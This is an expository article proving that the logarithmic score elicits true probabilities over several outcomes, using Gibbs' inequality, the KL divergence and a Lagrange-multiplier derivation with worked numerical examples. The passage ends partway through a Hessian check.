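# Why the logarithmic score elicits the true conditional distribution: proofs for forecasts over several outcomes

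## What does it mean for a score to elicit a forecaster's probabilities?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by assigning a number to the forecaster's stated probabilities and the outcome that occurred. The idea developed in meteorology, where forecasters wanted to check their predictions. Economists now use scoring rules to elicit people's beliefs, and statisticians use them to fit models to data. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that public forecasting sites use them too. Metaculus grades its users with the logarithmic score, while Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

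The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and it rains, the score is ln 0.7. A forecaster who wants the best average score has exactly one best report, which is the probabilities he or she actually holds. The score elicits these probabilities in the sense that it gives the forecaster a reason to report them to the person asking.

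### Outcomes, forecasts and log loss

An outcome set is a finite list of K outcomes, exactly one of which occurs. Three named candidates in an election form an outcome set only if nobody else can win.

A forecast over K outcomes is a vector q = (q_1, …, q_K), where q_k is the probability assigned to outcome k. The entries are non-negative and sum to 1, and the set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. With three outcomes, the simplex is a triangle. Each corner assigns probability 1 to a single outcome, and the interior contains the forecasts that give every outcome a positive probability. The true distribution is p, which may differ from the reported forecast q. For example, p might be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

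When outcome k occurs, the logarithmic score of the report is ln q_k. The score is never positive, because no probability exceeds 1, and it is 0 only when the forecaster gave probability 1 to the outcome that occurred. The log loss is −ln q_k, so lower is better, and it is infinite when q_k = 0. Halving the probability on the outcome that occurs adds ln 2, about 0.693, to the loss, whether the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

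Scores can be defined with either sign. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat a score as a reward to maximise. Waghmare and Ziegel, like most of the more recent literature, treat it as a penalty to minimise, and they concede that "loss function" might then be the better name. The base of the logarithm is also a matter of convention. Switching from the natural logarithm to base 2 multiplies every loss by about 1.443 and doesn't change the ranking of forecasts.

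### Proper and strictly proper

A single log loss depends on luck. The expected log loss averages over the outcomes, weighting each by its true probability:

L(p, q) = −(p_1 ln q_1 + p_2 ln q_2 + … + p_K ln q_K)

An outcome with p_k = 0 adds nothing to the sum, even if q_k = 0 as well. In the example, an honest report has a loss of 0.693, 1.204 or 1.609, depending on the outcome, and their weighted average is 1.030.

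A loss is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. For the log loss, this means that L(p, p) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and q in the simplex. The inequality must hold for every p because whoever sets the rule does not know the forecaster's p. A loss is strictly proper if equality holds only when q = p. The log loss is strictly proper. L(p, p) is the entropy of p, and L(p, q) exceeds it by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

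A reader can infer p from q only if the score is strictly proper. In the course notes *Convexity and incentive design* (2019), Border remarks that a constant score is proper, even though it gives the forecaster the same amount whether the report is honest or not. Gneiting and Raftery give a less trivial example, the zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome with the highest reported probability occurs and 0 otherwise. With p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an honest report scores 0.5 on average, but so does (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) or any other report that gives outcome 1 the highest probability.

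For two outcomes, basic calculus is enough to prove that the logarithmic score is strictly proper. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) gives the example of a coin that the forecaster expects to land heads with probability 0.4. If the forecaster reports probability q_1 for heads and 1 − q_1 for tails, the expected score is 0.4 ln q_1 + 0.6 ln(1 − q_1). This function is concave, and its derivative, 0.4/q_1 − 0.6/(1 − q_1), is zero only at q_1 = 0.4, so the expected score is highest only when the forecaster reports 0.4. With three or more outcomes, the report has more than one free number, and this one-variable argument no longer suffices.

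Border notes that multiplying a proper score by a positive constant and adding another constant keeps it proper, so the base of the logarithm doesn't matter. Waghmare and Ziegel also allow adding any amount that depends only on the outcome, since the forecaster's report has no effect on it. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which meteorologists often use, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. A skill score divides a forecaster's average improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. This divisor varies with the outcomes, so it changes how much weight each outcome carries.

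### Expectations and single results

Under a proper score, honest reporting is best in expectation, but another report can score better on a particular outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) but reports (0.6, 0.36, 0.04), lowering the probability of outcome 3 and raising the other two by a fifth. If outcome 1 or 2 occurs, the altered report's loss is lower than the honest report's by ln 1.2, or 0.182. If outcome 3 occurs, its loss is higher by ln 5, or 1.609. Given the forecaster's beliefs, the altered report has an 80% chance of scoring better. But it raises the expected loss from 1.030 to 1.206, because 0.2 × 1.609 is greater than 0.8 × 0.182.

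Over ten independent rounds with the same p, the shaded report still has a probability of about 0.38 of finishing with the lower total loss, but over a hundred rounds that probability falls to about 0.006. This is why the usual practice, as Waghmare and Ziegel describe it, is to compare forecasters by their average loss over many forecasts. The definition does not require repetition, though, because a forecaster who will answer only one question can still work out beforehand which report has the lowest expected loss.

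### A score that rewards exaggeration

The linear score pays q_k when outcome k occurs. It looks fair enough, since more probability on the right outcome earns more money. For someone who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the expected payment is

0.5 q_1 + 0.3 q_2 + 0.2 q_3

and honesty brings in 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Now let the forecaster move probability towards outcome 1. Every unit taken from outcome 2 loses 0.3 and gains 0.5. Moving all of the 0.3 that sits there lifts the expected payment to 0.44, and moving the 0.2 from outcome 3 as well lifts it to 0.50. The rate of gain never falls, so there is no reason to stop before (1, 0, 0). Nor can any report do better than that. The expected payment is a weighted average of the numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with the reported probabilities as weights, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member.

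| Report, for a forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Expected linear payment (higher is better) | Expected log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.333 | 1.099 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.380 | 1.030 |
| (0.6, 0.36, 0.04) | 0.416 | 1.206 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.495 | 2.313 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.500 | infinite |

The reports are overconfident, and they also lose information. A forecaster who believes (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) does best by reporting (1, 0, 0), and so does one who believes (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The recipient therefore learns which outcome the forecaster thinks is most likely, but not how likely the forecaster thinks it is.

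Gneiting and Raftery show the same fault for continuous quantities, where the linear score is the reported density at the observed value. A forecaster who believes the quantity has a standard normal distribution expects a higher score from reporting a uniform distribution centred on zero than from reporting the normal one, if the uniform distribution extends less than about 0.83 to each side.

### Two meanings of "true"

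When we speak of eliciting an "honest" forecast, the true distribution p can be read as the forecaster's own belief. That belief need not be accurate. Suppose the forecaster believes that three outcomes have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but they really occur with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The forecaster expects an average loss of 1.030 from an honest report but will average about 1.305, which is worse than the 1.099 from giving each outcome a probability of one third. The score has still elicited what the forecaster believed.

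In estimation, p is instead the distribution that generates the data, and q is a model of it. There may be no forecaster with motives at all. Suppose that a statistician has 100 observations, of which 50 are outcome 1, 30 are outcome 2 and 20 are outcome 3. The average log loss of a model q on these data is

−(50 ln q_1 + 30 ln q_2 + 20 ln q_3) / 100

which is exactly L(p, q) with the observed frequencies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the place of p. Strict propriety therefore picks out those frequencies as the unique best fit. This is the familiar method of maximum likelihood, which both reviews treat as a special case of fitting by a strictly proper score. Observed frequencies are not the true probabilities, of course. The best fit approaches the truth only as the data accumulate, and when the statistician searches within a restricted family of models, the family has to contain the true distribution.

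Elicitation and estimation both rest on the inequality L(p, p) ≤ L(p, q), where p and q are points of the simplex. The proof doesn't depend on where p came from, so a proof for beliefs also holds for data-generating distributions. In elicitation, the conclusion is that the forecaster has no reason to misreport, and in estimation it is that every wrong model has a higher expected loss than the right one.

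### Where the idea came from

People made probability forecasts of the weather before there was any theory of how to score them. Border traces these forecasts to W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905, and quotes an American critic, E. B. Garriott, who complained of "the bewildering complication of uncertainties" they involved. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a score that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow and credits the statistician I. J. Good with a proof for the logarithmic score. Good presented the work to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 as a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. The lecture was published in 1952 as *Rational Decisions* and reprinted in a 1992 collection.

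In 1956 John McCarthy characterised all the strictly proper scores on a finite outcome set in terms of convex functions. He stated the result without proof, and Hendrickson and Buehler proved it in full in 1971. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he would reveal "his actual subjective probabilities" and also carry out the experiments his client would have wanted. He also mentioned that Gleason had found an error in the case of only two possible weathers, but McCarthy had lost interest by then and never worked out exactly what was at issue.

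Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea of a proper score back at least to Good, and the word "proper" to a later paper by Winkler and Murphy, from 1968.

### What the incentive depends on

The inequality is a mathematical fact, and using it to motivate a forecaster requires further assumptions about the setting. The most obvious is that someone observes which outcome occurred. If the scorer learns only that outcome 1 did not happen, an honest forecaster's penalty in the running example might be −ln 0.3 or −ln 0.2, and the scorer cannot tell which applies.

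The forecast must also not affect the outcome. The definition of propriety holds p fixed while q varies. But a published forecast of a bank run can help cause the run. In that case p depends on the report q, so comparing reports at one fixed p no longer describes the forecaster's choice.

Finally, the forecaster must care only about the expected score. If the score is money, this means valuing each extra unit of money equally, an assumption that Savage, quoted by Carvalho, thought "presumably tolerable if only moderate sums of money are involved". Carvalho gives the example of a person whose satisfaction from a sum of money is its logarithm. If the linear score pays this person q_k, their satisfaction is ln q_k, so the score that led everyone else to report (1, 0, 0) elicits this person's beliefs exactly. The logarithmic score can also fail to elicit beliefs when the forecaster cares about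 something other than the expected score. If a prize goes to whoever has the lower log loss on a single question, and the only rival holds the same beliefs and reports them honestly, then reporting (0.6, 0.36, 0.04) is better than reporting honestly, because it wins with probability 0.8.

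## Why is expected log loss lowest at the true distribution?

The inequality L(p, p) ≤ L(p, q), with equality only when q = p, is Gibbs' inequality, named after the physicist J. Willard Gibbs. Its short proof uses one fact about the logarithm.

### A proof from a tangent line

For every positive number t,

ln t ≤ t − 1

and the two sides are equal only at t = 1. To see why, take the gap t − 1 − ln t. Its derivative is 1 − 1/t, which is negative below t = 1 and positive above it. The gap therefore shrinks until t = 1, where it is zero, and grows from there on. On a graph, the line t − 1 touches the logarithm at t = 1 and lies above it everywhere else.

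Now compare a report q with the true distribution p. Some outcomes may be null, meaning that their true probability is zero. Null outcomes add nothing to the expected loss, so let Σ stand for a sum over the possible outcomes only, those with p_k > 0. Suppose for the moment that q gives each of them a positive probability. Then

L(p, p) − L(p, q) = Σ p_k ln(q_k / p_k)

Each ratio q_k / p_k is a positive number, so it can take the place of t:

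Σ p_k ln(q_k / p_k) ≤ Σ p_k (q_k / p_k − 1) = Σ q_k − Σ p_k

The p_k sum to 1 over the possible outcomes, because null outcomes have no share of the true probability. The q_k may sum to less than 1, because the forecaster may have put some probability on null outcomes. If that wasted probability is m, the right-hand side is (1 − m) − 1 = −m, and so

L(p, q) − L(p, p) ≥ m ≥ 0

No report has a lower expected log loss than the true distribution, and a report that assigns total probability m to impossible outcomes has an expected loss at least m higher.

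It remains to show that no other report ties. If q ties with p, then m = 0 and ln t = t − 1 in every term of the sum, since no term can make up for a shortfall in another. Equality holds only at t = 1, so q_k = p_k for every possible outcome. These q_k sum to 1, so q_k = p_k = 0 for every null outcome.

### A proof from Jensen's inequality

A function is concave if a straight line joining two points of its graph never rises above the graph. For such a function, Jensen's inequality puts the average of the function's values at or below the function's value at the average. Applied to the logarithm, with the ratios q_k / p_k as the values and the p_k as the weights, it gives

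Σ p_k ln(q_k / p_k) ≤ ln(Σ p_k × q_k / p_k) = ln(1 − m) ≤ 0

The left-hand side is L(p, p) − L(p, q) again, so this proves the same result. It also gives a slightly better bound, because the extra loss is at least −ln(1 − m), which is larger than m whenever m is positive. For example, if p = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the report is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the report puts m = 0.2 on an outcome with true probability zero. The bound is then 0.223, and the actual extra loss is 0.224.

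The proof of uniqueness uses the strict concavity of the logarithm, which means that the line joining any two points of its graph lies strictly below the graph between them. Jensen's inequality is therefore an equality only if the ratio q_k / p_k is the same for every possible outcome. Equal ratios alone do not make q equal to p. With p = (0.6, 0.4, 0), the report q = (0.48, 0.32, 0.2) has a ratio of 0.8 for both possible outcomes, so Jensen's inequality holds with equality, but the expected log loss is still 0.223 above its minimum. The step ln(1 − m) ≤ 0, where m is the probability q assigns to impossible outcomes, excludes this report because equality there requires m = 0. When m = 0, the common ratio must be 1, so q = p.

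A function that is concave but not strictly concave would not give uniqueness. If we replace ln t by the straight line t − 1, the sum Σ p_k (q_k / p_k − 1) is zero for every report that assigns no probability to outcomes with p_k = 0, so all those reports tie.

The two proofs are closely related. Lecture notes from IIT Hyderabad prove Jensen's inequality by drawing the tangent at the average value and using the fact that the graph stays on one side of it. Here the average ratio is 1 − m. When m = 0, the tangent to ln t at the average is t − 1, and the Jensen argument becomes the first proof. McGill University's *The Kullback-Leibler Divergence* uses Jensen's inequality for the bound and ln t ≤ t − 1 for uniqueness, though either is enough to prove both. Neither proof treats the problem as constrained optimisation, as the Lagrange and Karush-Kuhn-Tucker arguments do.

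### Entropy and divergence

Adding and subtracting the honest forecaster's expected loss splits the expected loss of any report into two parts:

L(p, q) = −Σ p_k ln p_k + Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

The entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, does not contain q, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. This loss remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities, because the outcome is still uncertain. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k), is the extra expected loss from reporting q instead of p. By Gibbs' inequality it is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) sets out the same split for continuous quantities, with integrals in place of sums.

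The following calculation takes p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the report q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). It uses natural logarithms, so the loss is in nats.

| Outcome | True probability | Loss of honest report | Loss of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Difference × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.511 | −0.091 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 2.303 | +0.139 |
| Expected value | | 1.030 | 1.077 | 0.047 |

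The entropy is 1.030 nats, the expected loss of the report is 1.077 and the divergence is 0.047. One term in the last column is negative, but Gibbs' inequality applies only to the column's sum.

Gibbs' inequality also gives the maximum entropy. A forecaster who assigns probability 1/K to each of K outcomes has a loss of ln K whatever happens. Reporting p cannot have a higher expected loss, so the entropy is at most ln K, with equality only when p is uniform. For three outcomes, the maximum is 1.099 nats. The entropy in the running example is close to this, so knowing p rather than only the number of outcomes lowers the forecaster's expected loss by just 0.069 nats.

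The divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on which distribution is the true one. If (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) were true and the forecaster reported (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the extra loss would be 0.040 rather than 0.047.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Kullback and Leibler introduced the divergence to tell two populations apart statistically. The quantity ln(p_k / q_k) measures how strongly an observation of outcome k favours p over q, and the divergence is its average when p is true. At 0.047 nats per observation, the expected evidence reaches ln 20, or odds of 20 to 1 in favour of p, after about 63 observations.

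*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a gambler who bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their bank, a strategy known as Kelly betting. The difference between the gambler's log score and the bookmaker's is then the logarithm of the factor by which the bank grows or shrinks. For example, a bookmaker who believes the probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) might offer fair odds on them, so a winning stake on outcome k returns 1/q_k times its size. A gambler who knows that the true distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) divides the whole bank between the outcomes in those proportions. Depending on the outcome, the bank is multiplied by 0.83, 1 or 2. The expected logarithm of this factor is 0.047, which equals the divergence and gives long-run growth of about 4.9% per round. By Gibbs' inequality, no other division of the bank gives faster long-run growth.

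### Zeros and infinite losses

The entropy formula contains the term p_k ln p_k, which is undefined when p_k = 0, so the convention is to set 0 ln 0 = 0. This matches the limit, since t ln t tends to zero as t does. For example, t ln t is about −0.007 at t = 0.001 and about −0.00001 at t = 0.000001. The same convention applies when an outcome has true probability zero and the forecaster also gives it probability zero.

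If the forecaster reports q_k = 0 for a possible outcome, the expected loss is infinite, however unlikely that outcome is. The first proof set this case aside. The honest report always does better, because its expected loss is the entropy, which is at most ln K. Calculus Subwiki's *Logarithmic scoring rule is proper* uses this fact to exclude such reports as candidates for the minimum. The comparison would fail only if both expected losses could be infinite. Gneiting and Raftery guard against this in general by restricting their theorem to "regular" scores, which can be minus infinity only for an outcome that the forecaster gave probability zero.

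The expected loss approaches infinity slowly as the reported probability of a possible outcome approaches zero. Suppose a forecaster believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) but lowers the reported probability of outcome 3 and raises the other two in proportion. Reporting 0.01 for outcome 3 adds 0.43 nats to the expected loss, reporting 0.001 adds 0.88, and reporting one in a million adds 2.26. Each further tenfold cut adds about 0.46. If an outcome's true probability is one in a million, reporting one in a billion adds only about 0.000006 nats, but reporting zero makes the expected loss infinite.

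MacKay notes that some people see the infinite penalty as a flaw in the logarithmic score, but compares it to what happens to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. The mathematics department at the University of York, where MacKay works, switched its football prediction tournament to log scores after 2014. Some players put all their probability on one outcome towards the end and finished with a score of minus infinity. Statisticians have a maxim against this, Cromwell's rule, which is never to give a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Under the theorem, a forecaster should still report zero for an outcome whose true probability is zero, but the maxim is meant for people who may be wrong about which outcomes those are.

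### The cost of small errors

Write the report as q_k = p_k + e_k, where the errors e_k sum to zero, and suppose that every outcome is possible. For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Putting e_k / p_k in the place of x gives

L(p, q) − L(p, p) = −Σ p_k ln(1 + e_k / p_k) ≈ −Σ e_k + ½ Σ e_k² / p_k

The errors sum to zero, so the first term vanishes, and the extra loss is approximately

½ Σ e_k² / p_k

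Huang and Zheng (2012), in *Linear Information Coupling Problems*, derive the formula this way and use it to turn problems about communication channels into linear algebra. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) states that the omitted terms shrink with the cube of the report's errors, so the approximation improves quickly as the report gets closer to the truth. The table below shows reports that move probability between outcomes 1 and 3 in the running example.

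| Report | Exact extra loss | Second-order formula |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.0475 | 0.0350 |
| (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | 0.0099 | 0.0088 |
| (0.51, 0.30, 0.19) | 0.00036 | 0.00035 |
| (0.49, 0.30, 0.21) | 0.00034 | 0.00035 |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.0305 | 0.0350 |

An error a tenth as large increases expected log loss by roughly a hundredth as much. Because the formula divides by p_k, an error of a given size adds more expected loss when it is on an unlikely outcome. With only two outcomes, the formula becomes ½ e² / (p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of one of them and e is the error in it. An error of 0.01 then adds about 0.0002 nats at p = 0.5 and nearly three times as much at p = 0.1.

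The formula gives the same increase in expected loss for errors in opposite directions, but the exact increases differ. Compared with the honest report, moving 0.1 towards the likeliest outcome raises the expected loss by 0.0475, and moving 0.1 away from it raises the loss by 0.0305. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves the two-outcome version, in which the more cautious of two forecasts that miss by the same amount has the lower expected log loss.

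However, the optimum is not flat in every direction. If an outcome has true probability zero, assigning it probability m raises expected log loss by at least m, so the increase is proportional to the error rather than to its square. With p = (0.6, 0.4, 0), the report (0.594, 0.396, 0.01) raises expected log loss by 0.010 nats, nearly thirty times the increase from the 0.01 error in the table.

The incentive to correct a small error among possible outcomes is weak. If a client pays £100 per nat, a forecaster who reports (0.51, 0.30, 0.19) instead of the true (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) loses less than 4 pence on average, so rounding to the nearest few per cent loses little money. But any error gives a positive expected extra loss, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it from below without relying on the approximation. The divergence is at least 2d², where d is the total probability that would have to move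 to turn p into q. For the report (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), this lower bound is 0.02 nats. The inequality also implies that if a report's expected extra loss is below 0.0002 nats, every probability in it is within 0.01 of the true value.

Small errors are also hard to detect from results. As the error shrinks, the expected difference between two forecasters' scores shrinks with its square, while the random variation in that difference shrinks only in proportion to the error. For the report (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the expected gap in average loss equals one standard deviation of that gap after about 50 questions. For (0.51, 0.30, 0.19), this takes about 5,700. MacKay makes a similar calculation for the Brier score on yes-or-no questions and finds that a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 0.1 has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions. MacKay won the York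 department's 2010 tournament by 0.002 and attributes the win to luck.

A forecaster can also lower the expected loss by learning more, which changes p and with it the entropy. Suppose a forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) could run a test that would change this belief to (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) or (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) with equal probability. Running the test and reporting honestly lowers the expected loss from 1.030 to 1.009. At £100 per nat, the test is worth about £2, so a forecaster who has to pay £5 for it will not run it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that all proper scores reward honest reporting of the expert's final belief, but differ in how much costly information they lead the expert to gather. The client could raise the payment per nat to make the test worth running, but only as far as the budget allows. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*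 (2021) therefore looks for the proper score that gives the strongest incentive to gather information under a limit on the expected payment.

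## What does the Lagrange multiplier argument show, and what does it leave unproved?

Many short proofs that the log loss is strictly proper use Lagrange multipliers to find which report q could minimise the expected log loss. The calculation takes a few lines and gives the right report, q = p, but does not by itself show that this report is a minimum. The proofs of Gibbs' inequality instead start with q = p and show that every other report has a higher expected log loss.

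### Finding the candidate

The usual way to minimize a function is to find where all its derivatives are zero. That fails here if the q_k can vary freely, because raising the probability of any possible outcome always lowers the expected loss. But the q_k must sum to 1, so a forecaster who raises one probability has to lower another.

Assume for now that every p_k and every q_k is positive. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q_k is −p_k/q_k, so adding a small amount h to q_k lowers the expected loss by about h × p_k/q_k. For example, if a forecaster believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) but reports (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the ratios p_k/q_k are 0.83, 1 and 2. Moving 0.01 from outcome 1 to outcome 3 should therefore lower the expected loss by about 0.01 × (2 − 0.83), or 0.0117 nats, and the exact reduction is 0.0107. Whenever two ratios differ, moving a small enough amount of probability from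 the outcome with the lower ratio to the one with the higher ratio lowers the expected loss, so all the ratios must be equal at any minimum.

Lagrange's method reaches the same condition by a recipe. Write the constraint as an expression that is zero when the constraint holds, multiply it by an unknown number λ (the multiplier), and add the result to the expected loss:

−Σ p_k ln q_k + λ(Σ q_k − 1)

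In this section, Σ runs over all K outcomes. Setting the derivative with respect to each q_k to zero gives

−p_k/q_k + λ = 0, so p_k/q_k = λ for every k

The multiplier is the common value of the ratios. To find it, rewrite the condition as p_k = λq_k and add up over the outcomes:

Σ p_k = λ Σ q_k

Both sums are 1, so λ = 1, and therefore q_k = p_k for every k.

Cover and Thomas's textbook *Elements of Information Theory* (2006) does the same calculation for Kelly betting on a horse race. The odds do not affect the best way to divide the money among the horses, because they only add a constant to the expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth. The book's multiplier is −1, opposite in sign to the one above, only because the book adds λ Σ q_k to a quantity to be maximised, whereas the derivation above adds it to a loss.

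### The price of probability

A multiplier measures how much the best achievable value changes when the constraint is loosened. Economists call it a shadow price. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain the name using the example of a firm that makes several goods from limited inputs. The multiplier on an input is the most the firm would pay for a little more of it.

The forecaster has a total probability of 1 to divide among the outcomes. If the scorer instead allowed reports that sum to c, the condition p_k = λq_k would still hold, but summing over the outcomes would give 1 = λc, so λ = 1/c. The best report would be c times p, and its expected loss would be the entropy of p minus ln c. At c = 1, the expected loss therefore falls at a rate of λ = 1 nat per unit of extra probability.

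A forecaster allowed to report a total of 1.01 could lower the expected loss by ln 1.01, or 0.00995. If a client pays £100 per nat, this is worth almost £1. It hardly matters where the forecaster puts the extra 0.01, because the ratio of true to reported probability is 1 for every outcome at the honest report. In the running example, adding all of it to outcome 3 saves 0.0098, and adding all of it to outcome 1 saves 0.0099.

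With no limit on the total, the forecaster could double every q_k and gain ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whichever outcome occurred. In the running example, reporting (1, 0.6, 0.4) would cut the expected loss from 1.030 to 0.337. Each further doubling would gain another 0.693 nats, so no report would be best. The first doubling gains less than the 1 nat it would gain if the multiplier stayed constant, because the multiplier falls from 1 to ½ as the total rises from 1 to 2.

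The Lagrange multiplier is 1 for every p and any number of outcomes, so the scorer can apply a penalty of 1 per unit of reported probability without knowing what the forecaster believes.

### A score that needs no constraint

Suppose the scorer accepts any positive numbers as a report and pays

ln q_k − Σ q_j

when outcome k occurs. The second term charges the forecaster 1 nat for each unit of probability in the report, on every outcome including those that did not occur. Doubling an honest report now gains 0.693 but costs 1, for a net loss of 0.307.

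The expected payment is Σ (p_k ln q_k − q_k). Each q_k appears in only one term of this sum, so the forecaster can choose it without considering the others. The derivative of that term is p_k/q_k − 1, which is positive when q_k is below p_k and negative when it is above. Each term is therefore largest at q_k = p_k, so the best report is p, which sums to 1 even though the forecaster was not required to report numbers that do.

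This also proves the original result when every p_k is positive. Among reports that sum to 1, the charge is always 1, so the new score is the logarithmic score minus 1. Since p sums to 1 and is best among all positive vectors, it is also best among those that sum to 1. The proof uses the value λ = 1 from the Lagrange calculation, but it compares p with every other positive report, not only nearby ones.

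With the charge, rescaling a report that doesn't sum to 1 so that it does raises the payment whatever the outcome. If the report sums to c, dividing every entry by c lowers the logarithm of the relevant entry by ln c and changes the charge from c to 1. The payment therefore changes by c − 1 − ln c, which is positive unless c = 1, because ln c ≤ c − 1 with equality only at c = 1, as in the tangent-line proof. For three outcomes, a report of (1, 1, 1) always scores −3, while (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) always scores about −2.10.

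Some philosophers need this property to argue that a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because, otherwise, some other set of beliefs would be more accurate in every possible case. *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (Pettigrew, 2020) points out that the plain logarithmic score cannot support this argument, because someone who is certain of every outcome at once gets a perfect score. Pettigrew therefore adds the penalty for total probability, calls the result the "enhanced log score", and credits Landes with identifying it in 2015 for another purpose. Pettigrew also argued that this score has a special advantage in justifying the standard rule for updating beliefs. Although the score is still strictly proper, Pettigrew's follow-up, *Update on updating* (2020), reports that it loses this advantage when beliefs cover combinations of outcomes as well as single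 ones.

Statisticians use the same device to make computation easier. Dümbgen, Hüsler and Rufibach (2007), in *Active Set and EM Algorithms for Log-Concave Densities*, fit a density to data by maximising the average log-likelihood. They subtract the density's total mass from this objective and drop the requirement that the mass be 1, a step they trace to Silverman in 1982. Without that constraint they can use fast Newton-type methods, which use the objective's slope and curvature to find its peak. The step is valid only if the family of candidates allows rescaling, so that any function with the wrong total can be divided by that total, and the set of all positive reports allows this.

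### Stationary points and minima

The usual textbook proof derives q = p from the Lagrange equations, then either stops or adds a quick check of second derivatives. The equations identify stationary points, where small changes to q that keep its probabilities summing to 1 have no first-order effect on the expected score. Such a point may be a minimum, a maximum or neither.

The Lagrange condition gives the honest report under the logarithmic score, but under another scoring rule it can give the worst report. Suppose the forecaster receives a score of q_k² when outcome k occurs and wants to maximize the expected score, Σ p_k q_k². The Lagrange condition is that 2p_k q_k has the same value for every outcome, so q_k must be proportional to 1/p_k. For someone who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the only solution is about (0.194, 0.323, 0.484). This report gives the highest probability to the least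 likely outcome, and its expected score of 0.097 is the lowest of any report. The honest report has an expected score of 0.160, and (1, 0, 0) has an expected score of 0.500.

*Elements of Information Theory* notes that its solution is only a stationary point, calls the proof by second derivatives "tedious", and finishes with Gibbs' inequality instead. Calculus Subwiki gives the same derivation but has only the note "Fill this in later" where the check for a minimum should be.

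We can fill the gap without second derivatives. In the running example, any report that gives some outcome a probability of 0.005 or less has an expected loss of at least 0.2 × ln 200, or 1.060, which is higher than the honest report's 1.030. The reports with every entry at least 0.005 form a closed and bounded set on which the loss is continuous, so the loss has a minimum there. The minimum cannot lie where an entry equals 0.005, because the loss there is too high. It must therefore be a stationary point, and p is the only solution of the Lagrange equations. The same argument works for any p with all entries positive, with a smaller cutoff if necessary.

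### Why the quick check fails

The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Log probability is strictly proper scoring rule*, an entry from 2024 in an online collection of proofs, does attempt a check. It works with the expected score, so it looks for a maximum. Its first proof for several outcomes removes the constraint by replacing q_K with 1 minus the other probabilities. The derivative with respect to each remaining q_j is then

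p_j/q_j − p_K/q_K

Setting this to zero again makes all the ratios equal. The entry calls their common value λ and then writes q_i = λp_i. This should be q_i = p_i/λ, but the error is harmless because λ = 1. The entry's second proof uses a Lagrange multiplier and refers back to the first proof for the remaining steps.

To show that the stationary point is the only maximum, the entry differentiates a second time with respect to the same q_j:

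−p_j/q_j² − p_K/q_K²

Because this second derivative is negative, the entry concludes that the function is concave. But it checks only the unmixed second derivatives, which describe what happens when one q_j changes and q_K changes by the opposite amount. It does not check the mixed second derivatives, which measure how the slope in one variable changes as another variable moves.

The function f(x, y) = −x² − y² + 4xy has zero first derivatives at the origin, and both its unmixed second derivatives are −2, but the origin is not a maximum. Moving away from the origin lowers f along either axis but raises it along the diagonal x = y = t, where f = 2t², so the origin is a saddle point. The course notes *Indefinite systems* give a similar example, x² − 6xy + y², which curves upwards along the axes. *Lecture 2-2*, from another optimisation course, explicitly warns against judging a matrix of second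 derivatives by its diagonal.

### Completing the second-derivative check

The conclusion in the Book of Statistical Proofs is correct, and the full set of second derivatives proves it. After q_K has gone, the expected score is

p_1 ln q_1 + … + p_{K−1} ln q_{K−1} + p_K ln(1 − q_1 − … − q_{K−1})

When q_K is written as one minus the other forecast probabilities, the second derivatives of the expected score form a (K − 1) × (K − 1) matrix, the Hessian. The diagonal entry for outcome j is −p_j/q_j² − p_K/q_K². Every off-diagonal entry is −p_K/q_K², because q_K depends on each of the other probabilities.

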